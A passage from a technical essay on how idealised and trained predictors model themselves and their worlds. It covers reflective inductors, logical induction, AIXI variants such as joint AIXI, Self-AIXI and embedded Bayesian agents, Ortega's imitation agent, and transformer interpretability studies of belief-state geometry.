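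An invented example with two hypotheses shows what this requires. The first is a register that always sends 0. The second is a contrary register that calls the inductor, receives a random bit that is 1 with the inductor's current probability q, and sends the opposite. If each has a weight of one half, then

q = ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − q),

which gives q = ⅓. The contrary register would send a 1 with a probability of ⅔, and the average of 0 and ⅔ is indeed ⅓.

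If the first reading is 0, the first hypothesis gains weight because it gave that reading probability 1, while the second gave it ⅓. The weights become ¾ and ¼, and the new consistent forecast is q = 0.2. A reading of 1 at any point rules out the first hypothesis, and q then stays at ½. The inductor can therefore learn from its record that the world is reacting to its forecasts, and find the forecast that stays correct.

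The real inductor covers far more hypotheses, including every computable universe (the agent together with its surroundings), and gives simpler universes more weight. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing, for example because other agents in it are also learning. Two agents can also predict each other without either having to simulate the other's simulation of it.

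Mixtures built on a reflective oracle achieve much the same, since they also include every computable world and give the true one positive weight. However, the oracle gives the probability for any machine the caller names, whereas the inductor gives an average over all its hypotheses, which reflects a particular machine only after the record has raised that machine's weight. The oracle also doesn't depend on a prior, so agents with quite different weights can share it. An inductor's answers depend on its own weights, so an agent with other weights may not be among its hypotheses.

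Neither device can run on the Life grid, since no computable predictor does well in every computable world.

### Prices for statements about the price

Logical induction lacks these exact guarantees, but a program can run it. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a given computation will output. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner sets the share's price each day, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices.

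For example, the statement "the 20-bit register sends a 1 at step 1,000,000" is either true or false, but the reasoner may not have had time to calculate which. If a fast trading strategy could profit forever from patterns in such statements, the prices would have to change to reflect those patterns. A logical inductor can therefore learn to predict the results of long computations before carrying them out.

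The contrary register corresponds to the statement, for each day n, "the price of this statement on day n is below 50 cents". A share in the statement is worth a dollar if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader could buy a share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and smoothly reduce its orders to nothing as the price approaches 50 cents. It would make at least 51 cents each day it bought or sold a full share, and a logical inductor can allow this on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any narrower range around 50 cents, so the prices must converge to 50 cents.

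A trader that switched from buying to selling exactly at 50 cents would profit every day at any price, so no prices could satisfy the criterion. *Logical Induction* (2016) avoids this by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices, so that prices can be found that no permitted trader can exploit. Continuity also made a correct forecast possible for a register whose response had no jump.

Trading across days also explains why a logical inductor trusts its later beliefs. Suppose a statement costs 40 cents today, and the reasoner estimates that its price next month will average 60 cents. If such gaps kept occurring and the estimates were sound, a trader could repeatedly profit by buying now and selling later. In the long run, today's prices must therefore agree with the expected later ones. The reasoner also defers to later prices when it reasons conditionally. If it supposes that next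 month's price will be above 70 cents, it should give the statement a probability of at least about 70%.

This deference can't apply at a sharp threshold. If the statement about its own price is priced at 50 cents or more on day n, it is certainly false, so a probability of 50% would be far too high. The theorem on trust therefore uses a blurred threshold, so that a price just above it counts only in part.

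These results describe the long run, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profits. The prices can be badly wrong for an arbitrarily long but finite time. Calculating a day's prices may also take too long to be useful on a grid that keeps changing. Wyeth remarks that the leading proposals for assigning probabilities to uncertain computations are claimed to beat all polynomial-time methods but take exponential time.

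The contrary register still does better against a logical inductor than against a reflective oracle. It can read each day's price exactly, and it sends a 1 if the price is below 50 cents and a 0 otherwise. A pattern that guesses whichever reading the price implies is more likely will be wrong every day, no matter how close the price is to 50 cents, except possibly when it is exactly 50 cents. With a reflective oracle, the pattern would guess right about half the time.

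## Agents that predict their own actions along with their inputs

An agent can't predict its inputs more than one step ahead without assuming something about its own actions in the meantime. In the box with the hidden bit, "reset" replaces the bit with a coin toss, "hold" leaves it alone, and one reading in ten is wrong. Suppose the pattern on the Life grid has just pressed reset and read a 1. The second reading from now has an 82% chance of being a 1 if the pattern holds twice, and a 50% chance if it resets at either step. If the pattern gives these two cases equal probability, it should forecast 66%.

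A planner avoids the problem by choosing its later actions now. Other agents predict their later actions from experience, as they predict their inputs.

### Planning without self-prediction

AIXI only plans. Each of its inputs e consists of an observation and a reward r, and its plans run up to some final step m. At step t it takes the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in

max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ).

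Here max(aₜ) picks the best of the possible actions at step t, and Σ(eₜ) adds up the results for all possible inputs. The last factor is Solomonoff's mixture, adapted to an agent that acts. Up to a constant factor,

ξ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p that answers these actions with these inputs, reading each action before it prints the input that follows.

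As before, the actions come from outside the model and have no probabilities. Because the formula takes a max over each later action, AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. It therefore plans as if nothing that happens in the world could change its policy.

To show what can go wrong, Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning such a room earns a reward of 10, knocking things over earns 0, and working in the corridor earns 4. The robot knocks things over on four out of five visits to the room, so a visit earns 2 on average.

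After a hundred visits, AIXI has recorded about 20 cases of cleaning, each with a reward of 10, and about 80 of knocking things over, each with a reward of 0. Its model of the room is correct, but it enters again because the formula assigns a value of 10 to its plan to enter and then clean. The agent with the trap in *World-models containing self-models* made the same mistake.

This assumes that the record contains the actions the robot actually performed. If it contained the intended actions, AIXI would learn that "clean" earns 10 only one time in five, and would stay in the corridor. Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened" version of AIXI recovers its intended actions by recalculating, at every step, what it would have chosen at each earlier step. It attributes any difference between those choices and the actions performed to the environment.

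Some effects of an agent's hardware don't cause this trouble. In a thought experiment by Nate Soares, a box destroys the prizes inside it if it detects too much heat from the agent's computing. Soares argued that AIXI could never understand the connection between its computing and the loss of the prizes. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI would learn the connection if it controlled which computations its hardware ran, because the heat would be one more effect of its actions. The radiation, however, changes the actions themselves.

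### One predictor for the whole sequence

An obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's M to the combined sequence a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ …, so that the same programs have to explain both the actions and the inputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies the resulting agent, *joint AIXI*. It plans as AIXI does, but takes the probability of each input from

M(eₜ | a₁ e₁ … aₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁ aₜ).

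AIXI reweights its programs only when an input arrives. Joint AIXI also reweights them after each of its own actions, favoring those that predicted the action well, and this affects its forecast of the next input.

M's error bound doesn't cover this agent, because the agent chooses its actions by searching through all futures, and nothing in the mixture can compute that search. It is hard to guarantee anything about such actions, so the paper considers the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

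The simplest environment it tests is an echo, where actions are 0 or 1 and each input copies the action before it. Suppose a 50-bit program describes the echo and treats the actions as coin tosses. After 1,000 actions and 1,000 copies, this program assigns the record a probability of 2^(−1,000), so M's total loss on the 2,000 symbols is at most about 1,050 bits. If M predicts the actions no better than coin tosses, it loses 1,000 bits on them, which leaves at most about 50 for the inputs. But if M loses only 900 bits on the actions, the same bound allows a loss of about 150 bits on the inputs, and this amount can grow as the record gets longer.

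The allowance can't grow if the actions are computable. For example, if a 300-bit program produces the actions, the mixture contains a hypothesis of about 350 bits that predicts the whole sequence of actions and inputs perfectly, so the loss on the inputs never exceeds about 350 bits.

A theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 shows that predictions of the inputs can get worse. They asked whether M learns a simple rule that holds at some positions when the rest of the sequence is arbitrary. They found a sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it, yet M's probability for the copied bit falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so it doesn't converge to 1. Such a sequence can't be computable.

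So for some series of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns the echo. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct inputs is a product of factors, infinitely many of which lie below a fixed number less than 1, so the product goes to zero. AIXI's own mixture, by contrast, includes the echo as one of its environments, so it gives the correct inputs at least a fixed positive probability whatever the actions. AIXI's guarantees therefore do not hold for joint AIXI's forecasts.

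The positive results concern a corrected M, whose probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1. Suppose a program can recognise certain positions in a sequence and compute the bits there from everything before them. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the corrected M's probability for the right bit at those positions then converges to 1, even if an adversary picks the other bits. The new paper concludes that a corrected joint mixture learns every computable deterministic environment that never stops sending inputs, for any series of actions.

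Together, the two theorems show where the uncorrected M goes wrong with the echo. The correction fixes the forecast, so the probability of the *wrong* bit must go to zero. The rest of the probability missing from the right bit must therefore belong to programs that print nothing more. Martin and colleagues interpret this probability as the chance of death. On that interpretation, an unlucky series of actions would make joint AIXI keep expecting to die.

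Nobody has shown that the positive result extends to random environments, and the paper describes this as unlikely. The positive result also gives no limit on how long learning takes. In the negative result, an adversary chooses the actions, so joint AIXI might never choose such a series itself.

### Learning a model of one's own policy

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keep the forecasts of actions and inputs separate. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture of environments, like AIXI's, and also a mixture of policies that it might be following:

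ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h).

Here h is the history so far, π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a next, and ω(π | h) is that policy's weight, which rises when the policy predicts the agent's actions well. The value of taking action a and then behaving as ζ predicts is

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) r + γ V(h a e)],

where the sum runs over the possible inputs e. The value V of a history is the average of Q over the actions that ζ predicts there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor 1 − γ gives a constant reward of r the value r. Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest Q.

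AIXI differs only in that its V is the value of the best action, not an average over the predicted ones. Self-AIXI optimises only its current action and predicts its later ones. This can still produce long-range planning, because each improved action becomes part of the history, from which ζ can learn to predict similar improvements later.

An example called "sink or swim", which Wyeth credits to a researcher writing as Diffractor, shows how this works and how it can fail. An agent on an island could jump into the water and swim to a better island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose γ is 0.9, the first island gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, the second gives 1 at every step, and drowning gives 0 forever. The agent still earns 0.6 on the step when it jumps.

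Suppose that Self-AIXI has no experience of the water and gives itself an even chance of swimming. Jumping is then worth

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.51.

Staying on the first island is worth 0.6, so Self-AIXI stays and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI values jumping at 0.96, so it jumps. If staying were worth only 0.4, Self-AIXI would value jumping at 0.49. It would then jump, choose to swim, and learn from this that it swims.

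Catt and colleagues prove that the expected value of Self-AIXI's behaviour, under its own mixture of environments, converges to AIXI's. They assume, among other things, that the policy Self-AIXI follows has positive weight in ζ. Its predictions of its own actions then converge to the actions it takes, so the gain from improving one more action shrinks to zero.

A small gain from changing one action doesn't guarantee that the whole policy is nearly optimal, as the island shows. The second assumption fills this gap. Call the difference between the best possible value and the value of the agent's own policy its *shortfall*. The assumption, which they call being "sensible off-policy", is that the expected shortfall after the worst alternative action is at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If one step of improvement can gain at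 most β, the expected shortfall is then less than

β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ at 0.9, α at 0.05 and β at 0.001, the limit is about 0.018.

The assumption fails on the island. The agent that stays has a shortfall of 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36. After jumping, its shortfall would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the self-model assigns a probability of 0.5 to drowning. The ratio of the second shortfall to the first is about 1.39, which is greater than 1/γ, about 1.11.

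Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for Self-AIXI except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the assumption essentially assumes the conclusion, since it gives the agent the knowledge that it would swim before it has ever jumped. The objection seems right if the agent's self-model has to learn about the water separately. With a richer self-model, the agent might infer from other situations that it takes the best available action, and so conclude that it would swim, but the proof doesn't show that this happens.

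Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better than that of AIXI in three and equally well in the other two.

Two papers in 2025 constructed a set of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own, which the 2023 paper didn't do. The work on limit-computable grains of truth by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues uses reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can use either these or its own reflective inductor. These constructions supply the missing grain of truth, but they don't remove the assumption about the island.

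### One mixture over whole universes

Self-AIXI predicts itself but keeps what it learns about itself apart from what it learns about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its *embedded Bayesian agents* consider hypotheses about a whole *universe* λ, which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its inputs. Their forecasts come from the mixture

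ρ = Σ w(λ) λ.

The weights change twice at every step. When the agent takes action a after history h, and when the input e then arrives, they become

w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

w(λ | h a e) = w(λ | h a) × λ(e | h a) / ρ(e | h a).

Joint AIXI updates in the same way, but these agents can use a class of universes that contains their own behaviour. One version plans every later action, using ρ's forecasts of the inputs. Another plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses ρ's forecasts of its own actions after that. With a one-step plan, this second version resembles Self-AIXI.

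As with the reflective inductor, ρ's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true universe has positive weight. The paper's condition is slightly more general, requiring only that ρ's probability is always at least a fixed fraction of the true universe's. The forecasts of the agent's own actions also converge, even for the full planner, which never uses them.

The true universe here includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's weights. If a designer changes the weights, the agent may act differently, which would change the universe it has to learn. AIXI's designer doesn't have this problem, because the environment stays the same whichever weights AIXI starts with.

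For a full planner, the results differ from those of an ordinary Bayesian agent only if the initial weights connect the agent's policy π with its environment ν. If w(λ) is simply w(π) × w(ν) for every universe, and every universe leaves every action and input possible, the paper proves that the two kinds of agent behave identically. It measures the connection by

log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

and calls this the *degree of functional similarity*.

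The connection follows if simpler universes get more weight. Suppose another pattern on the Life grid might run the same 1,000-bit program as our agent, and that specifying this takes 20 bits. A universe with two copies then needs about 1,020 bits, while one with two unrelated programs of that length needs about 2,000, so the degree of similarity is about 980 bits. The total prediction loss in a universe λ with weight w(λ) is at most −log w(λ), so recognising the copy lowers the limit from about 2,000 bits to about 1,020.

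A smaller limit on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and the paper mentions cases in which connected and separate weights give the same forecasts. The paper also proves that connected weights predict at least as well as separate ones on average, if the average over universes uses the connected weights. An agent whose weights exaggerate how often other agents resemble it could still do worse in the real world.

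### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Similarity matters most when an agent has to act without seeing what another agent does. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0.

An ordinary game-theoretic player holds the other player's move fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is.

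An embedded Bayesian agent changes the weights it gives to possible universes when it considers an action. In every universe where the other player is an exact copy of the agent and both face the same situation, the other player makes the same move as the agent, provided neither chooses at random. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the copy is inexact. If the other player matches the agent's move with probability s, whichever move that is, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s. The agent should cooperate if s is above ¾. For example, when s is 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2.

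A preference for simple universes doesn't produce such a high s by itself. In the example with 20 extra bits, the universe with a copy has far more weight than any single universe with an unrelated player, but there are so many universes with unrelated players that the copy may have a probability of only about one in a million.

The agent then needs evidence. Suppose the only remaining alternative to a copy is a player who tosses coins, and the pattern has seen the other player make the same choice as itself 22 times in a row in other situations. A coin-tosser would do this with probability 2^(−22), so the odds that the other player is a copy rise from about one in a million to about four to one. The other player now matches the pattern's next move with probability 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.9, and the pattern should cooperate. After only 20 matching choices, the odds would be even, s would be ¾,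 and both moves would be worth 1.5.

The paper proves that in repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come to play close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its moves correlate with the others' moves. The agents' beliefs about what actually happens are nearly correct, but they may disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this kind can include mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

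### Evidence or intervention

The cooperating agent treats its own move as evidence about another player. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues that an agent's own actions are interventions and should never count as evidence. His agent also uses a universal mixture over complete histories of actions and observations, but the weight of a program p after t steps is proportional to

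w(p) × p(o₁ | a₁) × p(o₂ | a₁ o₁ a₂) × … × p(oₜ | a₁ o₁ … aₜ).

The formula leaves out the probabilities that p assigned to the actions. The agent draws its next action at random from the actions that the remaining programs predict.

Ortega considers two programs that agree completely about how the world responds but predict different actions. Suppose one presses button A 90% of the time, the other presses it 10% of the time, and both start with equal weight. If the agent pressed A by chance and counted this as evidence, the first program's weight would rise to 0.9, and the probability of pressing A again would rise from 50% to 82%, although the agent had learned nothing about the world. The agent would behave as if a single coin toss at the start had picked one of the programs for it to follow forever. Under his rule, the probability stays at 50%.

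This drift is a problem for an agent that draws its actions from its mixture. It doesn't harm a planner's forecasts of its inputs, because both programs predict the same inputs. The drift harms the planner only if its programs connect actions with something in the world.

Ortega points out that this often happens when an agent learns from others, whose actions depend on information the learner may lack. Suppose the pattern has watched many players reach for one of two boxes that are equally likely to hold a prize. The players could see a hint and chose correctly 90% of the time. Now the pattern has to choose without the hint. If it treats its own reach as evidence of where the prize is, as it did theirs, it concludes that reaching left makes the left box 90% likely to hold the prize. Ortega's rule gives the correct probability, 50%.

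The same 90% figure was a good reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because a shared program still determines both moves when the pattern makes its choice. With the boxes, the players' choices matched the prize because of the hint, and the pattern's choice doesn't depend on any hint. A rule that ignores all actions gets the boxes right but would defect against an exact copy, because it would forecast the same move from the copy for both actions.

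An agent that counts actions as evidence can correct its mistake about the boxes if its mixture also contains the right hypothesis. The false hypothesis, "my choices are as well informed as theirs", assigns a win in each game a probability of 0.9, while the true one assigns it 0.5. The false hypothesis therefore loses about 0.74 bits per game to the true one on average, so even a 20-bit initial advantage is gone after about 27 games. The agent cannot make this correction in a situation that comes up only once.

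Ignoring actions when updating weights gives a stronger guarantee for predicting inputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a mixture that combines all the joint hypotheses' forecasts of inputs but updates their weights on inputs alone, as Ortega does. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every series of inputs at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does. So, unlike joint AIXI, it learns the echo whatever the actions are.

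But an agent that learns nothing from its own actions has trouble predicting them. The cleaning robot needs its past behaviour in irradiated rooms as evidence of what it will do there. Under Ortega's rule, it could learn about that behaviour only from observations that show it, such as a camera image of its own arm. Self-AIXI avoids this problem by keeping separate weights, so that the robot's actions change its forecasts of its later actions without changing its beliefs about the environment. This separation gives the right answer for the robot and the boxes, but the wrong one in the twin dilemma, because there the agent's policy is information about its environment.

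| Agent | What it learns from its own actions | How it handles its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Nothing | Plans them |
| Joint AIXI | About itself and the world | Plans them |
| Self-AIXI | About itself only | Predicts them |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | About itself and the world | Plans or predicts them, depending on the version |
| Ortega's agent | Nothing | Draws each one from its forecast when the time comes |

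The two sides disagree less when both rules are limited to forecasts that experience can test. Wyeth shows that if a universal mixture contains the true universe, the choice between one joint mixture and separate ones makes little difference in the long run. When the hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture includes the combination of the separate mixtures as one of its hypotheses, and each separate mixture can include the relevant half of the joint one. The two therefore agree up to a constant factor, and Wyeth regards the difference as only an initial bias. That bias still matters in a twin dilemma played only once.

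Ortega's alternative also has a theorem, but it is about imitation, not reward. For each action, a coin toss decides whether the agent or the world supplies it. When the world does, the agent sees the action and can learn from it. The theorem requires that the agent cannot tell in advance who will act and that the toss does not depend on what the world would do. Suppose a single program in the mixture, with weight 2^(−200), describes the world and fixes every action the world would take. If the agent and the world act equally often, the agent's actions differ from the world's at most 139 times on average. If the agent supplies nine actions in ten, the limit is nine times as high, about 1,248.

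The proof relies on the agent's forecast being equally good whether or not the agent then has to act. This isn't guaranteed for a learner that can tell demonstrations from its own turns, because a rule it learned from watching might not apply when it acts. The pattern and the boxes are an example, since the hint is visible only when others choose.

### Actions that the agent is sure it will not take

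An agent that predicts itself well considers some of its possible actions very unlikely. To decide whether to take one anyway, it must predict what would follow, and that prediction comes from the hypotheses that gave the action a nonzero probability.

If an action had a probability of zero, the forecast would require dividing by zero. The embedded Bayesian agents avoid this with a condition called a *grain of uncertainty*, which requires ρ to give every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition. Wyeth notes that mixtures built on a reflective oracle always meet it too, even if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its decisions. He leaves open what happens as the probability of an action approaches zero.

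Suppose that an agent in a prisoner's dilemma puts 99% of its weight on universes in which both players certainly cooperate, 0.8% on universes in which it tosses a coin and the other player cooperates, and 0.2% on universes in which both defect. To evaluate defecting, the agent conditions on it, which eliminates the first group. The coin-tossing universes gave defection a probability of one half, so they keep 0.4%, and the last group keeps its full 0.2%. The other player therefore cooperates with probability ⅔ if the agent defects. This makes defecting worth about 2.33, and the agent defects.

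If we swap the two small weights, the probability that the other player cooperates after a defection becomes 1/9, defecting is worth about 1.22, and the agent cooperates. In both cases the agent was at least 99% sure that it would cooperate. Its action depends on how it divided the last 1% of its weight, and a record of cooperation gives little evidence about how to divide it. Similarly, the joint causal states of an agent with a fixed routine leave out whatever matters only to actions outside the routine.

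Wyeth tried to show that an agent behaves well if it trusts itself enough. His agent, *self-reflective AIXI*, has one joint mixture over machines with a reflective oracle and plans only its current action. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that correctly describes both this environment and the agent's own policy. The theorem was that, for any chosen distance, a small enough δ would put the agent's expected reward within that distance of the best possible. The expected reward would stay within that distance if discounting were geometric and there were only one best action at every step.

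Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. His proof assumed that the agent assigns roughly correct values to its alternatives, but the agent may undervalue actions it never takes.

For example, suppose the agent on the island puts 99.9% of its weight on the correct hypothesis that it stays on the first island forever, and nearly all the rest on a universe in which it jumps and drowns. Jumping contradicts the correct hypothesis, so the agent evaluates jumping almost entirely by the hypothesis in which it drowns. It therefore values jumping at 0.06 and stays, as the correct hypothesis predicted. It knows its policy and its environment almost perfectly, yet it gets 0.6 where 0.96 was possible. Reducing δ doesn't help, because considering a jump rules out the correct hypothesis however much weight it had.

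AIXI's way of planning would get the agent off the island but would also send the robot back into the irradiated rooms. Wyeth suggests that a trade-off like this may be unavoidable, and that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem.

A little noise in the agent's actions would also help. Wyeth considers hardware that sometimes replaces the chosen action and always gives every action at least some fixed probability. If the oracle machines can compute the environment, the policy and the noise, the agent's forecasts for every action become accurate, and its choices approach the best ones available given the noise. On the island, the agent would eventually jump by accident. Once in the water it would usually swim, because it can see that swimming is better, and each swim would give it less reason to expect to drown.

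## What experiments with trained predictors show

Most of the ideal predictors in the theory are uncomputable or far too slow to run, but people can run neural networks and look inside them. A network is a program with many adjustable values, and training changes these values so that the network gives a higher probability to the symbol that came next in its training data. Training includes no description of the machine that generated the data, so researchers can test whether a bounded predictor comes to model that machine from the data alone.

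### Records from random programs

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They ran random programs in a universal language with seven instructions, each for up to 1,000 steps, and recorded up to 256 symbols of output from each. They trained each network on about 64 million of these outputs, without the programs that produced them. A network trained perfectly on such data would make the same predictions as the computable version of Solomonoff's M.

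Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture M, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss. They took the program behind each output, removed redundant instructions and calculated the probability of drawing the shortened program. If that probability is 2^(−60), M loses at most 60 bits on the whole output. On average, all the networks had a lower loss than this limit. But many other programs may print the same output, so M's loss could be much lower still. The networks did worse on the outputs of longer programs, as Solomonoff's error bound would suggest.

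A stricter test used sources for which the best predictor is computable. In these sources, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the values of those bits determine how many of them matter. The largest *transformer*, a network that can look back at all earlier symbols at once, matched the best predictor, as did the largest LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. On records of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the LSTMs still predicted well but the transformers didn't. The transformers had apparently not learned an update rule that they could apply indefinitely.

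These tests measured only forecasts, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks have Solomonoff's universality. Two networks might make the same forecasts in different ways, so finding out whether a network models the machine requires looking inside it.

### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) with *hidden Markov models*, machines that move at random between hidden states and send a symbol at each move, like the device that sends its 1s in pairs. An observer who knows the machine can predict its symbols from a belief about which hidden state it is in.

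The first machine, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about its hidden state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The beliefs reached from different records form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3's output, recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for every possible input, and fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct beliefs. The points this map produced closely resembled the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input and fitted the map again, it sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

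In Mess3, the belief and the forecast of the next symbol determine each other, so this result can't show that the network keeps anything beyond that forecast. The second machine sends two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. The second bit is a fair coin toss whatever the first was, so a predictor that kept only its forecast of the next bit would lose the first bit, which it needs to predict the third.

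The transformer preserved such distinctions. This machine has 36 belief states, and the distances between them closely matched the distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). The distances between next-symbol forecasts matched the distances between representations much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer represented the whole set of beliefs, and the close match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers.

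The theory of causal states implies that an agent that relies only on its memory must keep these distinctions. The argument applies less directly to a transformer, which can access earlier inputs. Someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the XOR machine perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form comes from training and isn't necessary for good prediction.

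In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer computes these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's *attention* step handles all earlier symbols in parallel. They found that attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol.

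One version of Mess3 used in these experiments stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15, then emits the new state's letter 60% of the time. Seeing a single A raises the probability of the A state by 27 percentage points, from 33% to 60%. The correction for that A is multiplied by 0.55 at each later step. Adding the corrections over a long run of As gives about 59 points, for a total of 93%. The correct belief is 82%, because an observer who already expects an A learns less from seeing another one.

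Such sums form their own fractal, which Piotrowski and colleagues found in the network just after the attention step. The next part of the layer turns this fractal into something close to the true beliefs, without the network carrying out Bayes' rule step by step.

### Machines that a language model has not seen before

Each of these transformers was trained on a single machine, so it had already learned which machine it was predicting. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models on 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters in the form "F Q V F Q". The language model had to infer both the machine and that machine's current state from the prompt alone, with no further training.

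Forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear maps from the models' internal activity recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the machine and the language model.

Those figures overstate how well the language models track each machine. The largest model typically forecast about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The linear maps also did surprisingly well on simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. For most machines the maps scored higher on the real sequences, and the size of the difference roughly followed the theory's predictions (correlations of 0.59 to 0.86).

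Balcells and colleagues also replaced the represented belief with a different one over the last ten letters. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the forecast changed to the one the new belief implies, so the models use this part of their activity to predict. But a belief includes the forecast of the next letter, and the replacement might have worked only by changing that part. It is unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later forecasts. Balcells and colleagues had selected machines that the language models predict well, so results might be weaker for other machines.

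The match is weaker in text that resembles ordinary writing. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network reading text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. A linear map from that layer picked the correct state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

### Worlds with several parts

Separate beliefs about the parts of a world can take far fewer numbers to describe than one joint belief. Suppose the record combines the outputs of five independent machines into one symbol, and each machine has a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten, two for each machine.

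In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on such records. Nothing in the data marked the five parts. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the network's activity fell to about ten, whereas representing the joint belief would have required 135. Larger networks with room for the whole joint belief gave similar results.

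An agent smaller than its world needs compact representations like these, but they lose accuracy when the parts are connected in ways that separate beliefs can't capture. Shai and colleagues found that, in that case, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and only gradually added the missing dimensions, so for part of their training they predicted with an oversimplified model of the world.

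*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two agents that each take the other's outputs as inputs. A transformer trained on the record of both represented its beliefs about each agent's hidden state separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing its belief about one agent moved its forecast about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. This steering was less precise for some processes.

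If each agent has three hidden states and the second has three possible actions, a joint belief takes up to 26 numbers, while separate beliefs take ten. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two agents in a loop can generate any joint process of two series. Any such process can therefore be divided this way, so the division doesn't mean that the network discovered two agents in the world. Whether the division saves memory depends on the process.

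The transformer here also observes two agents without being either of them, and its forecasts affect neither. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) suggest looking inside networks for beliefs about themselves or about their interaction with their surroundings. They point out that before calling something in a network a world model, one should ask whether it models the environment, the agent or both together.

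### What competent agents must know

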